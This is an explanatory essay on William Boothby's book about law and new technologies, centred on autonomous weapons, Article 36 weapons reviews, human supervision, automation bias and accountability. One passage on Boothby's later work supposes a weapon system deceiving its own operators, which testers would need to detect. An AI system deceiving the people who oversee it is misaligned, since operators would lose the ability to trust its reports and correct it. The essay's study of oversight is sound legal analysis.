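# William H. Boothby's "New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace"

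## The book and the law it starts from

*New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace* (2019) is a collection of fifteen chapters on how law deals with new technologies, from cyber tools and autonomous weapons to brain implants and spacecraft, in war and in civilian life. William H. Boothby edited the book, and Cambridge University Press published it online in December 2018. Boothby is a British military lawyer who retired from the Royal Air Force in July 2011 as an air commodore and Deputy Director of Legal Services. He has written textbooks on weapons and on targeting, and he belonged to the expert group behind the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial restatement of how international law applies to cyber warfare. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile *Dr William Boothby* lists a later book of his on AI warfare and the law, from January 2025.

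The collection has three parts. Chapters 1 to 4 set out the law, chapters 5 to 14 take one technology each (human enhancement gets two chapters), and chapter 15 draws the threads together. Boothby wrote seven of the fifteen himself: the introduction, the chapters on weapons and on the conduct of hostilities, those on cyber capabilities, on automated and autonomous technologies and on biometrics (the recognition of people by bodily traits), and the conclusion. The others are by:

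- Rob McLaughlin: military technology outside armed conflict (chapter 4)
- Ioana Maria Puscas: military human enhancement (7)
- Heather A. Harrison Dinniss: the law on human enhancement (8)
- Harry Aitken and Hitoshi Nasu: "human degradation", meaning technologies that impair people (9)
- Kobi Leins and Diana M. Bowman: nanomaterials (10)
- Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg: naval technologies (11)
- Melissa de Zwart: outer space (12)
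- David P. Fidler: artificial brains and brain–computer interfaces (13)

Each technology chapter is meant to explain the technology, apply the law of war to it, and then look at some peacetime uses and the rules for those. The chapter on autonomy, for instance, covers weapons as well as surgery, civil aviation and driverless cars. Boothby chose technologies that matter in both war and peace and left many others out. O'Connor (2020), reviewing the book in *Global Change, Peace & Security*, called it "formidable" and thought any volume on so large a subject had to be incomplete.

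Boothby completed the manuscript on 15 April 2018 and considered later changes in regulation or advances in technology "somewhat tangential" to a book meant to compare how governments and legislatures approach the problem. That seems fair for the comparison, but less so for passages that depend on what a machine could do in 2018. Readers of the chapters on artificial intelligence need to keep the date in mind.

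### Why war and peace are in one book

Boothby had the idea for the book while revising an earlier textbook, *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict*, for its 2016 edition. That textbook treated new technologies only in connection with warfare, and it struck him that many of them also had civilian uses, and perhaps civilian origins. In the past, technologies usually passed from armies to the public. Radar, for example, which states developed during the Second World War, became one of the foundations of safe civil aviation. Boothby suspects that this pattern owed at least as much to the huge sums states spent on arms, particularly around the two world wars, as to the need to solve battlefield problems. More recently, military budgets have shrunk somewhat while consumer spending has grown fast, so now, "arguably", peacetime demand drives invention and armies adapt the results.

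Boothby gives no figures for this shift, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He is interested in how the same technology moves between military and civilian use, in either direction. A device may come under the law of war when soldiers use it in hostilities, and under domestic law and human rights law when a hospital or an airline uses it. Two sets of rule-makers with different aims then have to deal with the same device. Boothby wants to know whether either can learn from the other, and he and his contributors hold that considering a technology under only one body of law risks a distorted view.

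Boothby (2019), in a post for *New Technologies Symposium*, a series on the legal blog Opinio Juris, also criticised how experts divide up their work. They run separate projects on artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, or write separate manuals for cyberspace and outer space, and so may miss how the technologies affect each other. As an example of the borrowing he has in mind, he suggested that the way regulators handle commercial nanotechnology might also suit the defence sector.

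It is unclear how far such borrowing can go. Aviation regulators aim to prevent all deaths, whereas the law of war permits killing and limits who may be killed and how, so a safety standard that works in one setting may have no counterpart in the other. Boothby expects the comparison to show that "one size does not fit all", and that rule-makers have to consider the particular technology, the setting, the existing law and the goal of any new rule.

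Boothby's main question in the introduction is whether people face these advances "unassisted by existing legal provision", or whether existing law, policy and military doctrine contain rules and principles that can show them how to cope.

In the preface, Boothby declines to tell readers what to conclude. He sees the contributors' job as laying out the facts and the rules, and says readers must decide which solutions to prefer and which to avoid. He took the same position after publication, writing when the symposium opened, "In a sense, there are no right answers, only questions and more questions." At its close four days later, he again hesitated to suggest conclusions because doing so would go against the philosophy of the book. The publisher's description, which promises "some of the answers", is slightly at odds with this, as is some of the content. That regulation must fit the particular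 technology is itself a conclusion, and McLaughlin (2019), in *New Technologies Symposium*, takes Boothby's chapter on autonomy to hold that existing law can, on the whole, manage many of the issues.

### Weapons law

Chapters 2 and 3 set out the tests used in the military half of the book. Both deal with the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how the parties to a war may fight it, which many writers call international humanitarian law. Much of this law is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it. Other states are still bound by customary law, which covers many of the same subjects and consists of rules that are binding because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

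Chapter 2 covers weapons law, which determines whether a weapon is lawful at all, whoever uses it. It starts from Article 35 of the Protocol, under which the parties' right to choose their methods or means of warfare "is not unlimited".

The same article forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Every weapon injures, so applying the rule means comparing the harm a weapon is bound to do with the military purpose it serves. A weapon breaks the rule if its design adds suffering without a matching military benefit. The rule mainly protects soldiers, even though the enemy may lawfully shoot them.

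The rule on indiscriminate weapons does more to protect civilians. Article 51 prohibits means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" and those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city breaks the first part of the rule. A contagious disease might break the second, even if the attacker could deliver it precisely, because nobody can control how far it spreads.

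Article 35 also bans any weapon or tactic if its user intends or can expect it to do "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. Damage must meet all three conditions, which sets a high bar. A separate 1976 convention, ENMOD, deals with the hostile manipulation of natural processes as a weapon.

These general principles cover every weapon, including those not yet invented. States also write ad hoc rules, each for one kind of weapon. Chapter 2 discusses many types of weapon, including poison, expanding bullets, asphyxiating gas, lasers, mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Some ad hoc rules are complete bans, such as the 1993 convention's prohibition of chemical weapons. Others restrict how or where a force may use a weapon that is itself lawful. An ad hoc rule is usually easier to apply than a general principle, because a lawyer only has to ask whether the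 object fits the description. But states must first agree on the rule, and if it rests only on a treaty, it does not bind states that have not joined the treaty.

No such rule existed for artificial intelligence in warfare when Boothby wrote about the book in 2019, so only general principles applied. McLaughlin expected new military technology in general to lack specific rules too, because rivalry between the major powers had made states reluctant to negotiate treaties. In such cases, lawyers reason by analogy. For example, they treat a cyber attack like a physical attack if its effects are similar. McLaughlin thought this was the best approach available, but he accepted that a major advance in artificial intelligence might one day make it barely workable.

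Article 36 requires states to apply these rules to a new weapon before it reaches the troops. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would break the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds that state, "in some or all circumstances". If lawyers took those words literally, they could not approve any weapon, since a soldier can misuse any of them. The usual reading limits the question to the weapon's normal or expected use.

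The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises states to begin the review as early as they can and to finish it before anyone uses the weapon. The reviewers may approve the weapon, reject it, demand changes to its design, or restrict how forces use it. Restrictions matter for new technology because a system that would be unlawful in a city may be acceptable in open desert or at sea.

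Article 36 has limits as a safeguard. The state that wants a weapon also reviews it, and the article doesn't require the state to publish its finding or show it to anyone. The article's express duty also binds only parties to the Protocol. Boothby goes further than the treaty text, describing chapter 2 as drawing attention to an obligation of "all States" to check new weapons, and new ways of fighting, against the rules that bind them. This wider view makes some sense, since a state that never checks its weapons can hardly know whether it is obeying the law.

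### Targeting law

A weapon that passes review may still be used unlawfully. Targeting law, which Boothby summarises in chapter 3, determines whether a particular attack is lawful.

The Protocol's basic rule is distinction. Article 48 requires each side in a conflict to tell civilians from combatants "at all times", and to tell civilian objects from military objectives. It may direct its operations only against the military ones. The Protocol defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces or to certain other fighting groups. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must treat them as one. Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

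Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it "in the circumstances ruling at the time, offers a definite military advantage". An object's status can therefore change from one day to the next. A bridge that carries only farm traffic is a civilian object, but it may become a military objective when tanks start to cross it. When in doubt about a house, a school or a place of worship, the attacker must presume that it is not serving the enemy's military effort.

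The proportionality rule applies when the target is lawful but civilians are near it. The Protocol prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula or number for deciding what is excessive. A commander has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage before the attack, though the two are unlike things. Whether the attack was proportionate therefore depends on what the commander could expect at the time, not on how many people died.

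Article 57 turns these duties into steps, under the heading of precautions in attack. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must:

1. do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
2. choose weapons and tactics so as to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimise it;
3. hold back from launching an attack if they expect disproportionate harm.

If it later becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The duty to verify targets is limited to what is "feasible". The article is also written on the assumption that somebody plans and decides on the attack, which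 fits poorly when a machine selects the target.

Weapons law covers the weapon itself, and targeting law covers how it is used in an attack. An ordinary rifle passes the tests of weapons law because a soldier can aim it at one person, its effects end with the bullet, and a normal bullet does not cause needless suffering in the legal sense. If the soldier fires it at a farmer who is taking no part in the fighting, the rifle is still lawful, but the attack breaks the rule of distinction. A soldier who shoots an enemy combatant with a poisoned bullet has chosen a lawful target but violated weapons law. If a pilot drops a large bomb on a single sniper in a crowded apartment block, the weapon and the target may both be lawful, but proportionality may still forbid the attack.

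### Outside armed conflict

Armed forces also use their technology outside armed conflict, where the law of armed conflict does not apply. An army drone that films a flooded town at home, for example, comes under other rules. McLaughlin, who spent more than two decades in the Royal Australian Navy as a seaman officer and a legal officer, covers these rules in Chapter 4.

McLaughlin examines Australian domestic law and adds examples from human rights law. According to Boothby's summary, the chapter also covers export controls, privacy, liability, the review of military technology that a state acquires, and status of forces arrangements, which set the legal position of troops in another country. Because Australian statutes do not bind other countries, the chapter is a better guide to the kinds of law that matter than to what a particular army may do. McLaughlin also points out that some of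 the international rules may apply alongside the law of armed conflict, and so may remain relevant after fighting begins.

It can be hard to say whether a case counts as warfare or law enforcement. Boothby gives the example of terrorists who take hostages, where an incapacitating chemical may seem the only way to end the siege. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using such an agent as a method of warfare but leaves room for its use in law enforcement. If the hostage-takers have some link to an armed conflict, the question is how distant that link must be before the police may use the agent. Boothby calls the issue "tricky" and not completely resolved.

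## How the book tests autonomous weapons against existing law

Chapter 6, Boothby's *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies* (2018), covers weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human help. Two law professors, Alejandro Chehtman and Markus Wagner, reviewed it for the Opinio Juris symposium in May 2019. The quotations from the chapter below come from their posts, Chehtman's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* and Wagner's *How Law and Autonomy (Should) Interact in War and Peace*, which give page numbers for them.

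### Four kinds of system

Boothby starts with "man on the loop" systems, in which the machine finds and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. (With a human *in* the loop, the machine must wait for a person to approve each attack.) He then turns to swarms, groups of craft that coordinate with one another. Neither reviewer quotes Boothby on swarms, but swarms clearly make supervision harder, since one person may have to follow dozens of machines at once.

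The other two categories differ in how the machine selects its target. In a highly automated weapon, algorithms fix the responses "by imposing rules of engagement and setting mission parameters" (Boothby, p. 142). An autonomous weapon applies "artificial reasoning as part of the decision-making process". A ship's gun that fires at any object approaching above a set speed is highly automated, because its engineers wrote the rule and know what will trigger it. A drone that compares camera images with patterns learned from thousands of photographs is closer to an autonomous weapon.

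The line between Boothby's two categories isn't very sharp. The drone's engineers may confine it to one valley and one type of vehicle, so that it has fixed mission parameters as well as learned patterns. The US Department of Defense puts both categories under one definition. Its doctrine, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Other, much narrower definitions reserve the word for machines that understand a commander's higher-level intent, a standard that few if any machines would have met in 2018. Wagner was glad that Boothby avoided these narrower definitions.

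On page 144 Boothby splits the work of an autonomous weapon into two decisions. The first is whether a person or object is a lawful target, and the second is whether attacking it would be lawful and appropriate. Roughly, the first is a matter of distinction, while the second involves proportionality, precautions in attack and what the commander wants. Good image recognition helps mostly with the first. A machine that always identifies tanks correctly may still be unable to determine whether the people standing next to one are civilians, or whether attacking another target would serve as well at less risk to them.

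### The legal test

Boothby holds that lawyers must judge new weapons "by reference to the existing weapons-law rules". The general principle against unnecessary suffering adds little for autonomous weapons because it mostly concerns the warhead, and a machine can carry the same warhead as a soldier. The rule against indiscriminate weapons matters more because software now partly directs the weapon.

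Boothby adds the criterion that someone or something must be able to carry out the duties of targeting law, such as taking precautions, when forces use the weapon. This is rarely an issue for most weapons. The reviewer of a rifle, for example, can leave it to the soldier who fires it to verify the target. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no soldier at that point, so the reviewer has to ask in advance who or what will verify the target. This makes it hard to keep weapons law separate from targeting law, as a reviewer can with a rifle.

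Boothby concluded on page 145 that offensive autonomous weapons were "unlikely to be capable of applying" distinction, proportionality and precautions by themselves, at least at that time. Wagner called this position centrist, as Boothby does not trust the technology to apply these rules but does not rule out that it one day will.

The finding is about the machines of 2018, and armed forces have since acquired more capable ones. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* said that US forces were using some new autonomous weapons in the war that began in February 2026. Neither example shows that a machine can weigh civilian harm. The drones Bullfrog targets have no crew, and an army can lawfully field a weapon that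 cannot follow the rules by itself as long as people make up for what it lacks.

Boothby writes that an autonomous weapon could be "potentially lawful" if a human "on the loop" supervises it. Chehtman points out that Boothby's reason is practical. He wants a person there to stop clear mistakes: an attack heading for a civilian or a civilian object, one that will cause disproportionate harm, one on medical personnel or cultural property, or one that the commander never intended. He does not rely on the arguments, made by some writers, that it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide to kill or that nobody would be accountable for its errors. This seems to imply that a machine that made few enough mistakes would not need a supervisor.

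A supervisor can only do this under certain conditions, which Boothby works out partly by comparison with a surgeon who oversees a surgical robot:

- "sufficient visibility of what the machine is deciding"
- "sufficient time to intervene"
- "sufficient skill and expertise"

All three depend on the word "sufficient", which Boothby doesn't quantify in the passages his reviewers quote. The third is also likely to weaken as the machines are used, since people who rarely take over from a machine get little practice at it. Boothby lists the need to keep enough human experience for meaningful intervention as one of the significant problems these technologies bring.

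As an alternative to live supervision, he also suggests "decisions made in advance of the mission" (p. 161), combined with technical limits on what the system may learn. Planners might restrict the weapon to one area, a few hours and one class of target. The limits on learning matter because a system that keeps learning after its Article 36 review is no longer quite the system the lawyers approved. Chehtman thinks armies are unlikely to accept such constraints, because doing so would mean giving up some of the advantages of artificial intelligence. This seems hasty, since engineers can train a system and freeze it before use, and it will still recognise tanks. How much the limits on area and time reduce the weapon's usefulness depends on the mission.

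### A drone over the desert and over a town

Suppose an army sends out a drone to find and destroy armoured vehicles. (This example isn't from the book.) The first mission is over desert, where that morning's reconnaissance showed an enemy column and nobody else for thirty kilometres. The planners limit the drone to that area, to two hours and to tracked vehicles above a certain size.

Tanks in an enemy column are military objectives, so the first of Boothby's two decisions requires only recognising a tank. The planners have largely made the second before launch, because they expect no civilians to be near the target. There is still some risk that a crew has climbed out to surrender, in which case the law protects them, or that a family has driven into the area since the morning. A supervisor might notice either, but the limits set in advance provide most of the protection.

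Now the army sends the same drone, with the same software and warhead, over a town, where it finds a tank parked beside a bus stop. The drone recognizes the tank as well as before, but that does little to establish whether an attack would be lawful, because the expected harm to civilians changes whenever a bus pulls in. The planners could not have assessed that harm the day before, so either the drone or its supervisor must do it. Writing in 2018, Boothby thought that leaving the assessment to the drone was unlikely to work.

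The supervisor may be badly placed to intervene. If the screen shows only an outline around the tank and a confidence score, the supervisor can't see the bus stop. If the drone fires two seconds after it recognises a target, the supervisor won't have time to stop it even if the bus stop is visible. If the enemy jams the video link, a human is no longer on the loop, so the drone would have to be built to hold its fire when the link fails.

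A reviewer could therefore approve this drone for the desert and refuse it for the town, or approve its use in the town only with a supervisor and a long delay before firing. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) supports this approach, treating distinction as a limit on when, where and under what restrictions forces may use autonomous weapons, not as grounds for a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

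### Whether the supervisor can do the job

Chehtman accepts much of Boothby's framework but doubts that a human on the loop is a sufficient safeguard, partly because supervisors can't see how the machine reaches its decisions. Companies keep their algorithms secret, and neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, are hard even for their users to understand.

Secrecy is easier to deal with than opacity, because a defence ministry can refuse to buy a system it isn't allowed to inspect. But opacity matters less for the supervision Boothby has in mind than Chehtman suggests. A supervisor who sees a missile heading for an ambulance doesn't need to know why the machine chose that target. The machine's reasons matter in less obvious cases, such as when it marks a vehicle as military and the supervisor sees only a farm truck. The machine may have detected a weapon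 the supervisor missed, or it may be wrong, and the supervisor can't tell which without some account of its reasons.

People in that position tend to accept the computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, especially when they are short of time. Psychologists call this automation bias. Chehtman's example is the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 (Chehtman gives the year as 2004). Patriot batteries of that period worked from fixed rules, so the case suggests that automation bias is a problem for highly automated weapons too, even when their rules are transparent.

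Supervisors may also have career reasons not to override a machine. Chehtman quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that an official who overrides a machine takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who leaves it alone can blame the machine. An army could try to change this through training and discipline, for instance by never punishing a supervisor for an honest decision to stop an attack. That policy might be hard to sustain if people on the supervisor's own side died because an attack was stopped.

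Chehtman's last objection is about speed, and he can quote Boothby in support. On page 159 Boothby writes that mass attacks may call for decisions "at a computer's, as opposed to at human, speed". An owner who bought the weapon for its speed is unlikely to slow it down so that a person can intervene. The objection is hard to answer for defence against incoming missiles, but it is weaker for the drone in the example above, which may circle for an hour and could wait thirty seconds for a supervisor without losing much. So the time condition is hardest to meet in defence, although Boothby's doubts on page 145 were about offensive weapons.

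Boothby replied to Chehtman in *Concluding Thoughts* on 10 May 2019. "I think you are right", he wrote, adding that much would depend on what the technology turned out to be able to do. He called the lack of transparency "troubling". This is a significant concession, because the chapter relies heavily on the human on the loop. He did not address automation bias, careers or speed separately. Better technology might make machines easier to understand, but it could well make automation bias worse, since people have less reason to check a machine that is nearly always right.

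### Who is responsible

Boothby did not accept that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible. According to Chehtman, he argues on page 152 that people will develop, acquire, test and manage these weapons, as they do today's sophisticated weapons with automated features. In its summary of the chapter, the publisher also stresses the "extensive human involvement" in operations that use learning systems.

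Wagner replied that having so many people involved is part of the problem. Some write the software, some decide to deploy the weapon, and some program the mission's parameters. It may be that none of them understands the whole system or how it will behave in the physical world, and technicians at the front would probably not understand the code even if they had access to it. Wagner has called such arrangements "systems of organized irresponsibility".

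Suppose the drone over the town hits the bus. The programmer could say that the software was meant for open country, the planner could say that the reviewers had approved it, and the supervisor could say that the screen showed a tank. Boothby can be right that each of them had duties before the attack, and Wagner can also be right that each has a plausible excuse when people ask afterwards who failed in those duties.

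An Article 36 review arguably should have caught the problem, but Wagner notes that lawyers have long thought these reviews ineffective. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons, although more than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I. Some states may conduct reviews without announcing it, but the gap is still very large. Buchan adds that artificial intelligence makes weapons harder to review, since developers can't always explain why a system acts as it does, and a commander in the field may have no technical expert to ask.

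Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, is more optimistic. People under fire also make decisions that nobody can reconstruct, whereas a computer can record the information it used and the options it rejected. In the bus case, such a record could show that the planner entered the wrong area, or that the supervisor had nine seconds to act and did nothing. It might not show why the network ignored the bus, so it would help more in judging the responsibility of planners and supervisors than that of programmers.

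In his reply of 10 May, Boothby agreed with Wagner that the book could have said more about assigning responsibility in complex systems, and that it would be hard to separate the responsibilities of those involved.

### Boothby's later work

Boothby returned to these questions in *AI Warfare and the Law* (2025), a free 540-page book that fills volume 104 of the US Naval War College's *International Law Studies*. In a post for Duke University's Lawfire blog, *Bill Boothby on his new book*, he said he wanted to get beyond the "somewhat generalised treatment" of earlier years, and named one of his own papers as a prime example. The new book breaks each rule of weapons law and targeting law down into the capabilities a system would need to comply.

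In his 2025 slides, also titled *AI Warfare and the Law*, Boothby asks whether an autonomous weapon attacking people can tell combatants from civilians and from those who are out of the fight, whether it recognises doubt, and whether it then presumes that the person is a civilian. For attacks on objects, he asks whether the system can assess how the enemy will use them later. For objects that matter because of their location, he suggests that having a human brief the system before the mission might help.

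This is more useful to an engineer than a general finding that machines are unlikely to comply, because a tester can check whether a system holds its fire when the image is blurred. Boothby also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and calls for realistic tests. He does not claim to have found every capability the law requires.

Boothby's basic approach has not changed. *‘AI Warfare and the Law’ by Bill Boothby* (van Coller, 2025) describes a book that still works from existing law and supports neither an absolute ban nor unrestricted development. Human supervision also remains part of his approach. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a reference on page 9 to a "human operator in or on the loop". In the slides, Boothby asks whether targeting law can be applied "e.g. by operator", which is close to his 2018 criterion.

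Boothby's view has changed more on responsibility. He now says that the standard answer at conferences, that the commander is always responsible, is too simple. According to the Lawfire post, the book sets out the duties of software designers, manufacturers, procurers, testers, legal reviewers and the officials who bring a weapon into service, as well as those of commanders and operators. This partly answers Wagner's objection, since blame is easier to assign if each person's duty is clear beforehand.

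Criminal responsibility remains difficult to assign. Boothby notes in the slides that machines have no criminal responsibility and that the crimes require intent and knowledge, which a commander who is unaware of the crime lacks. A commander may still be liable for failing to prevent crimes that he or she should have known about, but it is unclear who the perpetrator would be. Boothby asks whether it could be the software designer. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) discusses adapting the rules on command responsibility and on accessories to a crime.

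Boothby has also come to treat opacity as a central problem. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (June 2026), he asked whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how a system produced them. The system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce "disastrously wrong output". He accepts that people make mistakes too, but thinks others can identify and learn from human errors, which may not be possible with a machine's. This is nearly the opposite of Filler's view.

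He stops short of saying that forces may use autonomous weapons only when someone can explain how they work. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and suggests that they set thresholds for different uses. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a ten, and most uses of force might require a high score. Testers would measure each system against its threshold, using realistic data and tasks. They would also check whether it reliably warns the operator of malfunctions, whatever the cause, including hacking, bias or deception by the system itself.

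There is still no agreed way to measure trustworthiness on such a scale, though Boothby points to research on the opacity of AI systems. His proposal also shifts much of the burden from the supervisor to the people who test and review the weapon. He writes that commanders are entitled to assume a system issued to them is lawful, within any limits set by the review or the state's instructions. That assumption is reasonable if the state has tested the system properly, but if Buchan's figures are roughly right, most states have no known procedure for doing so.

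## Whether autonomous weapons need new law

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, had been calling for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. By 2018 many academics agreed with it, but Boothby did not. His chapter considers proposals for new law, including a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that states extend by adding a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict.

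### Why Boothby did not support a ban

Chehtman reports that Boothby thought it more rational to look first at how much autonomous weapons, if properly developed, might reduce the harm done in war. They could decide faster than people, take in more data and calculate better, which would protect the side that used them and help it win. They might also spare civilians. Boothby writes that a machine's targeting decisions would not be affected by "fear, anger, vengeance", panic, tiredness or other human failings (p. 160).

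The argument has some merit. Frightened soldiers at checkpoints have fired on families whose cars did not stop in time, and a machine could wait longer because it has no life to lose. But the argument compares a soldier who panics with a machine that works. Machines also fail, and a software fault, unlike one soldier's mistake, is present in every copy of the weapon until somebody finds it. Nobody had the evidence in 2018 to say whether soldiers or autonomous weapons would kill more civilians, and Boothby was writing about the weapons' potential.

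His other reason follows from his legal test. He accepted that the machines of the time probably couldn't follow targeting law by themselves, but he was more interested in whether they would be lawful if they could. If lawfulness depends on what a system can do, a ban seems unnecessary for machines that can't tell soldiers from civilians, because existing law already forbids armies to rely on them. It also seems too broad, because it would exclude later machines that can.

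This is a good argument against a permanent ban on all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against a ban on particular types, because it depends on states applying the general principles honestly to weapons they badly want. A ban takes that judgement away from them. It is also easier for a lawyer to decide whether a laser is designed to blind people than whether a neural network is discriminating enough.

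### Meaningful human control

Some states and campaigners wanted to require "meaningful human control", a proposed standard for how much say people must keep over a weapon's use of force. No treaty required it in 2018, and Chehtman describes it as a political requirement. Boothby cites a discussion of the idea at a 2016 meeting of CCW experts (p. 161). As Chehtman reads Boothby, a human on the loop would meet the standard even in offensive attacks, and planners' decisions before the mission might also meet it, provided there are limits on what the machine may learn.

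On that reading, the standard requires little that Boothby didn't already want for practical reasons. Others think it requires more. In the example of the drone sent to destroy tanks in a desert, the planners chose the area, the two-hour period and the kind of vehicle, but nobody chose the particular tank. Boothby could count that as meaningful control, but someone who thinks control means choosing each target could not. The phrase has been useful to diplomats partly because it doesn't specify how much control is needed, but for the same reason, agreeing to it would settle little.

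The term "meaningful human control" remains in use, as in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November that urged states to act now to preserve such control over the use of force.

### Aircraft, surgery and cars

Boothby also looked at how civilian regulators handled machines that act by themselves. According to the publisher's summary, the chapter examines rules and guidance from the British and American aviation authorities, the US Food and Drug Administration, and the American, British and German legislatures.

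In early 2018 these bodies were asking for quite different things. The two aviation authorities generally required the operator of a small drone to keep it in sight. Autopilots already did most of the flying in airliners, and the American authority, worried about pilots' skills, had urged airlines in 2013 to let them fly by hand more often. The FDA treated surgical robots as medical devices, and those it had cleared generally worked under a surgeon's direct control. Germany had changed its road traffic law in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention from the road while the car drove itself, as long as they stayed alert enough to take over. The British Parliament was considering a bill requiring insurers to pay the victims of a self-driving car first and argue about fault afterwards. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill on driverless cars, but the Senate had not.

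California went further with a 2012 law that required its Department of Motor Vehicles to approve driverless cars once the manufacturer had tested them enough to satisfy the department that they were safe on public roads. Under rules that took effect in April 2018, companies could apply to run cars with nobody at the wheel. They had to specify the conditions the car could handle and, for tests without a driver, keep a communications link to a remote operator.

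Boothby preferred an approach in which, as Wagner summarises it, the regulator examines what the technology can do and then assesses whether it is acceptable. The order matters because a rule that a driver must stay alert assumes that the car needs a driver, whereas California allowed a company to show that its car did not.

Some of this applies well to weapons. A reviewer who approves a drone for open desert but not for a town is doing much the same as a car maker that certifies its vehicle only for dry motorways in daylight. Data recorders would help investigators in either setting. Armies, like airlines, also have trouble keeping up the skills of the people who supervise the machines.

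Surgery is a closer comparison in one respect. Chehtman notes that a surgeon overseeing a robot, like a person supervising a weapon, has to make evaluative judgements that go beyond arithmetic. But surgeons harm patients for the patients' own good, usually with their consent.

The analogy with driverless cars is weaker when it comes to a weapon's purpose. A road regulator can compare a driverless car with human drivers by counting deaths per million miles, and fewer is always better. A weapon has to kill some people and spare others, sometimes in the same street, and the rule of proportionality allows some civilian deaths, so no single score could show that the weapon was good enough.

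Autonomous weapons are also harder to test than cars, which a company can drive on the same roads its customers will use. An army can't fully test a weapon against a real enemy without going to war, and the enemy will try to fool the weapon in ways the testers did not think of.

No outside regulator can suspend an army's use of autonomous weapons the way one can suspend a company's driverless cars. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. Under Article 36, the state that wants a weapon judges whether it is lawful, and the civilians who bear most of the risk often live in another country and have no vote in the state that decides.

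Boothby also expected that automation in surgery, aviation and road transport "may well" make automated weapons less controversial (p. 179). This is plausible, but it would be a poor reason to accept the weapons, because a good record on motorways is no evidence that a machine would make sound decisions in battle.

### Wagner's objection

On page 181, Boothby called his preference for California's method a "somewhat cold application of rather legalistic logic". Wagner thought Boothby should have examined the consequences of that logic more closely, especially for weapons, because decisions about an attack routinely involve taking lives. He wrote that it might be difficult "to put the genie back in the bottle", particularly if autonomous weapons make it politically easier to start or continue a war.

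Boothby replied in May 2019 that the approach might be cold and clinical, "but it does at least have the merit of logic". That answers the complaint about tone, but Wagner also made a practical point. Somebody has to build a weapon to find out what it can do, and by then generals may have planned around it and rivals may have copied it. A finding that the weapon is unacceptable would then be hardest to act on.

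Boothby's method is even harder to apply to the worry that governments will fight more often if few of their soldiers are at risk. A reviewer can check whether a weapon hits the right targets, but how often a government fights is not a fact about the weapon, and weapons law doesn't cover it. Someone who thinks this is the main danger has a reason to want new law even if every autonomous weapon passes Boothby's test.

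### What Boothby says about new rules now

Van Coller reports that Boothby's 2025 book considers it "probably unrealistic" to expect new law on military AI soon, and therefore concentrates on what existing law requires. In his 2025 slides, Boothby noted that there was still no law made specifically for AI. He thought the CCW talks might produce a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, but he called the outcome uncertain.

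This reason differs in kind from those Boothby gave in 2018, when he argued that a ban would be a mistake. Someone can expect that states won't agree on rules soon and still think they should. Either way, a lawyer who has to advise an army next month needs to know what the present law requires.

### The Red Cross's case for a treaty

The ICRC wants states to adopt binding rules urgently, and gives its reasons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025, reissued in 2026. Much of the paper is compatible with Boothby's chapter. The ICRC holds that existing rules apply to every technology, that they already forbid some autonomous weapons, and that armies can use others lawfully. Most autonomous weapons now in service attack missiles, radars or warships, usually away from civilians and with a person watching who can intervene.

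The ICRC is concerned that armies are loosening their limits on where, for how long and against what targets they use autonomous weapons. Once someone switches on such a weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The ICRC argues that the user therefore can't say in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. Commanders have to judge beforehand every strike it might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. They can do this only if the area is small, the time short and the range of targets narrow.

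The paper asks for a treaty with two prohibitions:

- weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain;
- weapons that states design or use to target human beings directly.

It wants all other autonomous weapons to be under effective human supervision, with limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operation. It would also confine them to places without civilians or civilian objects.

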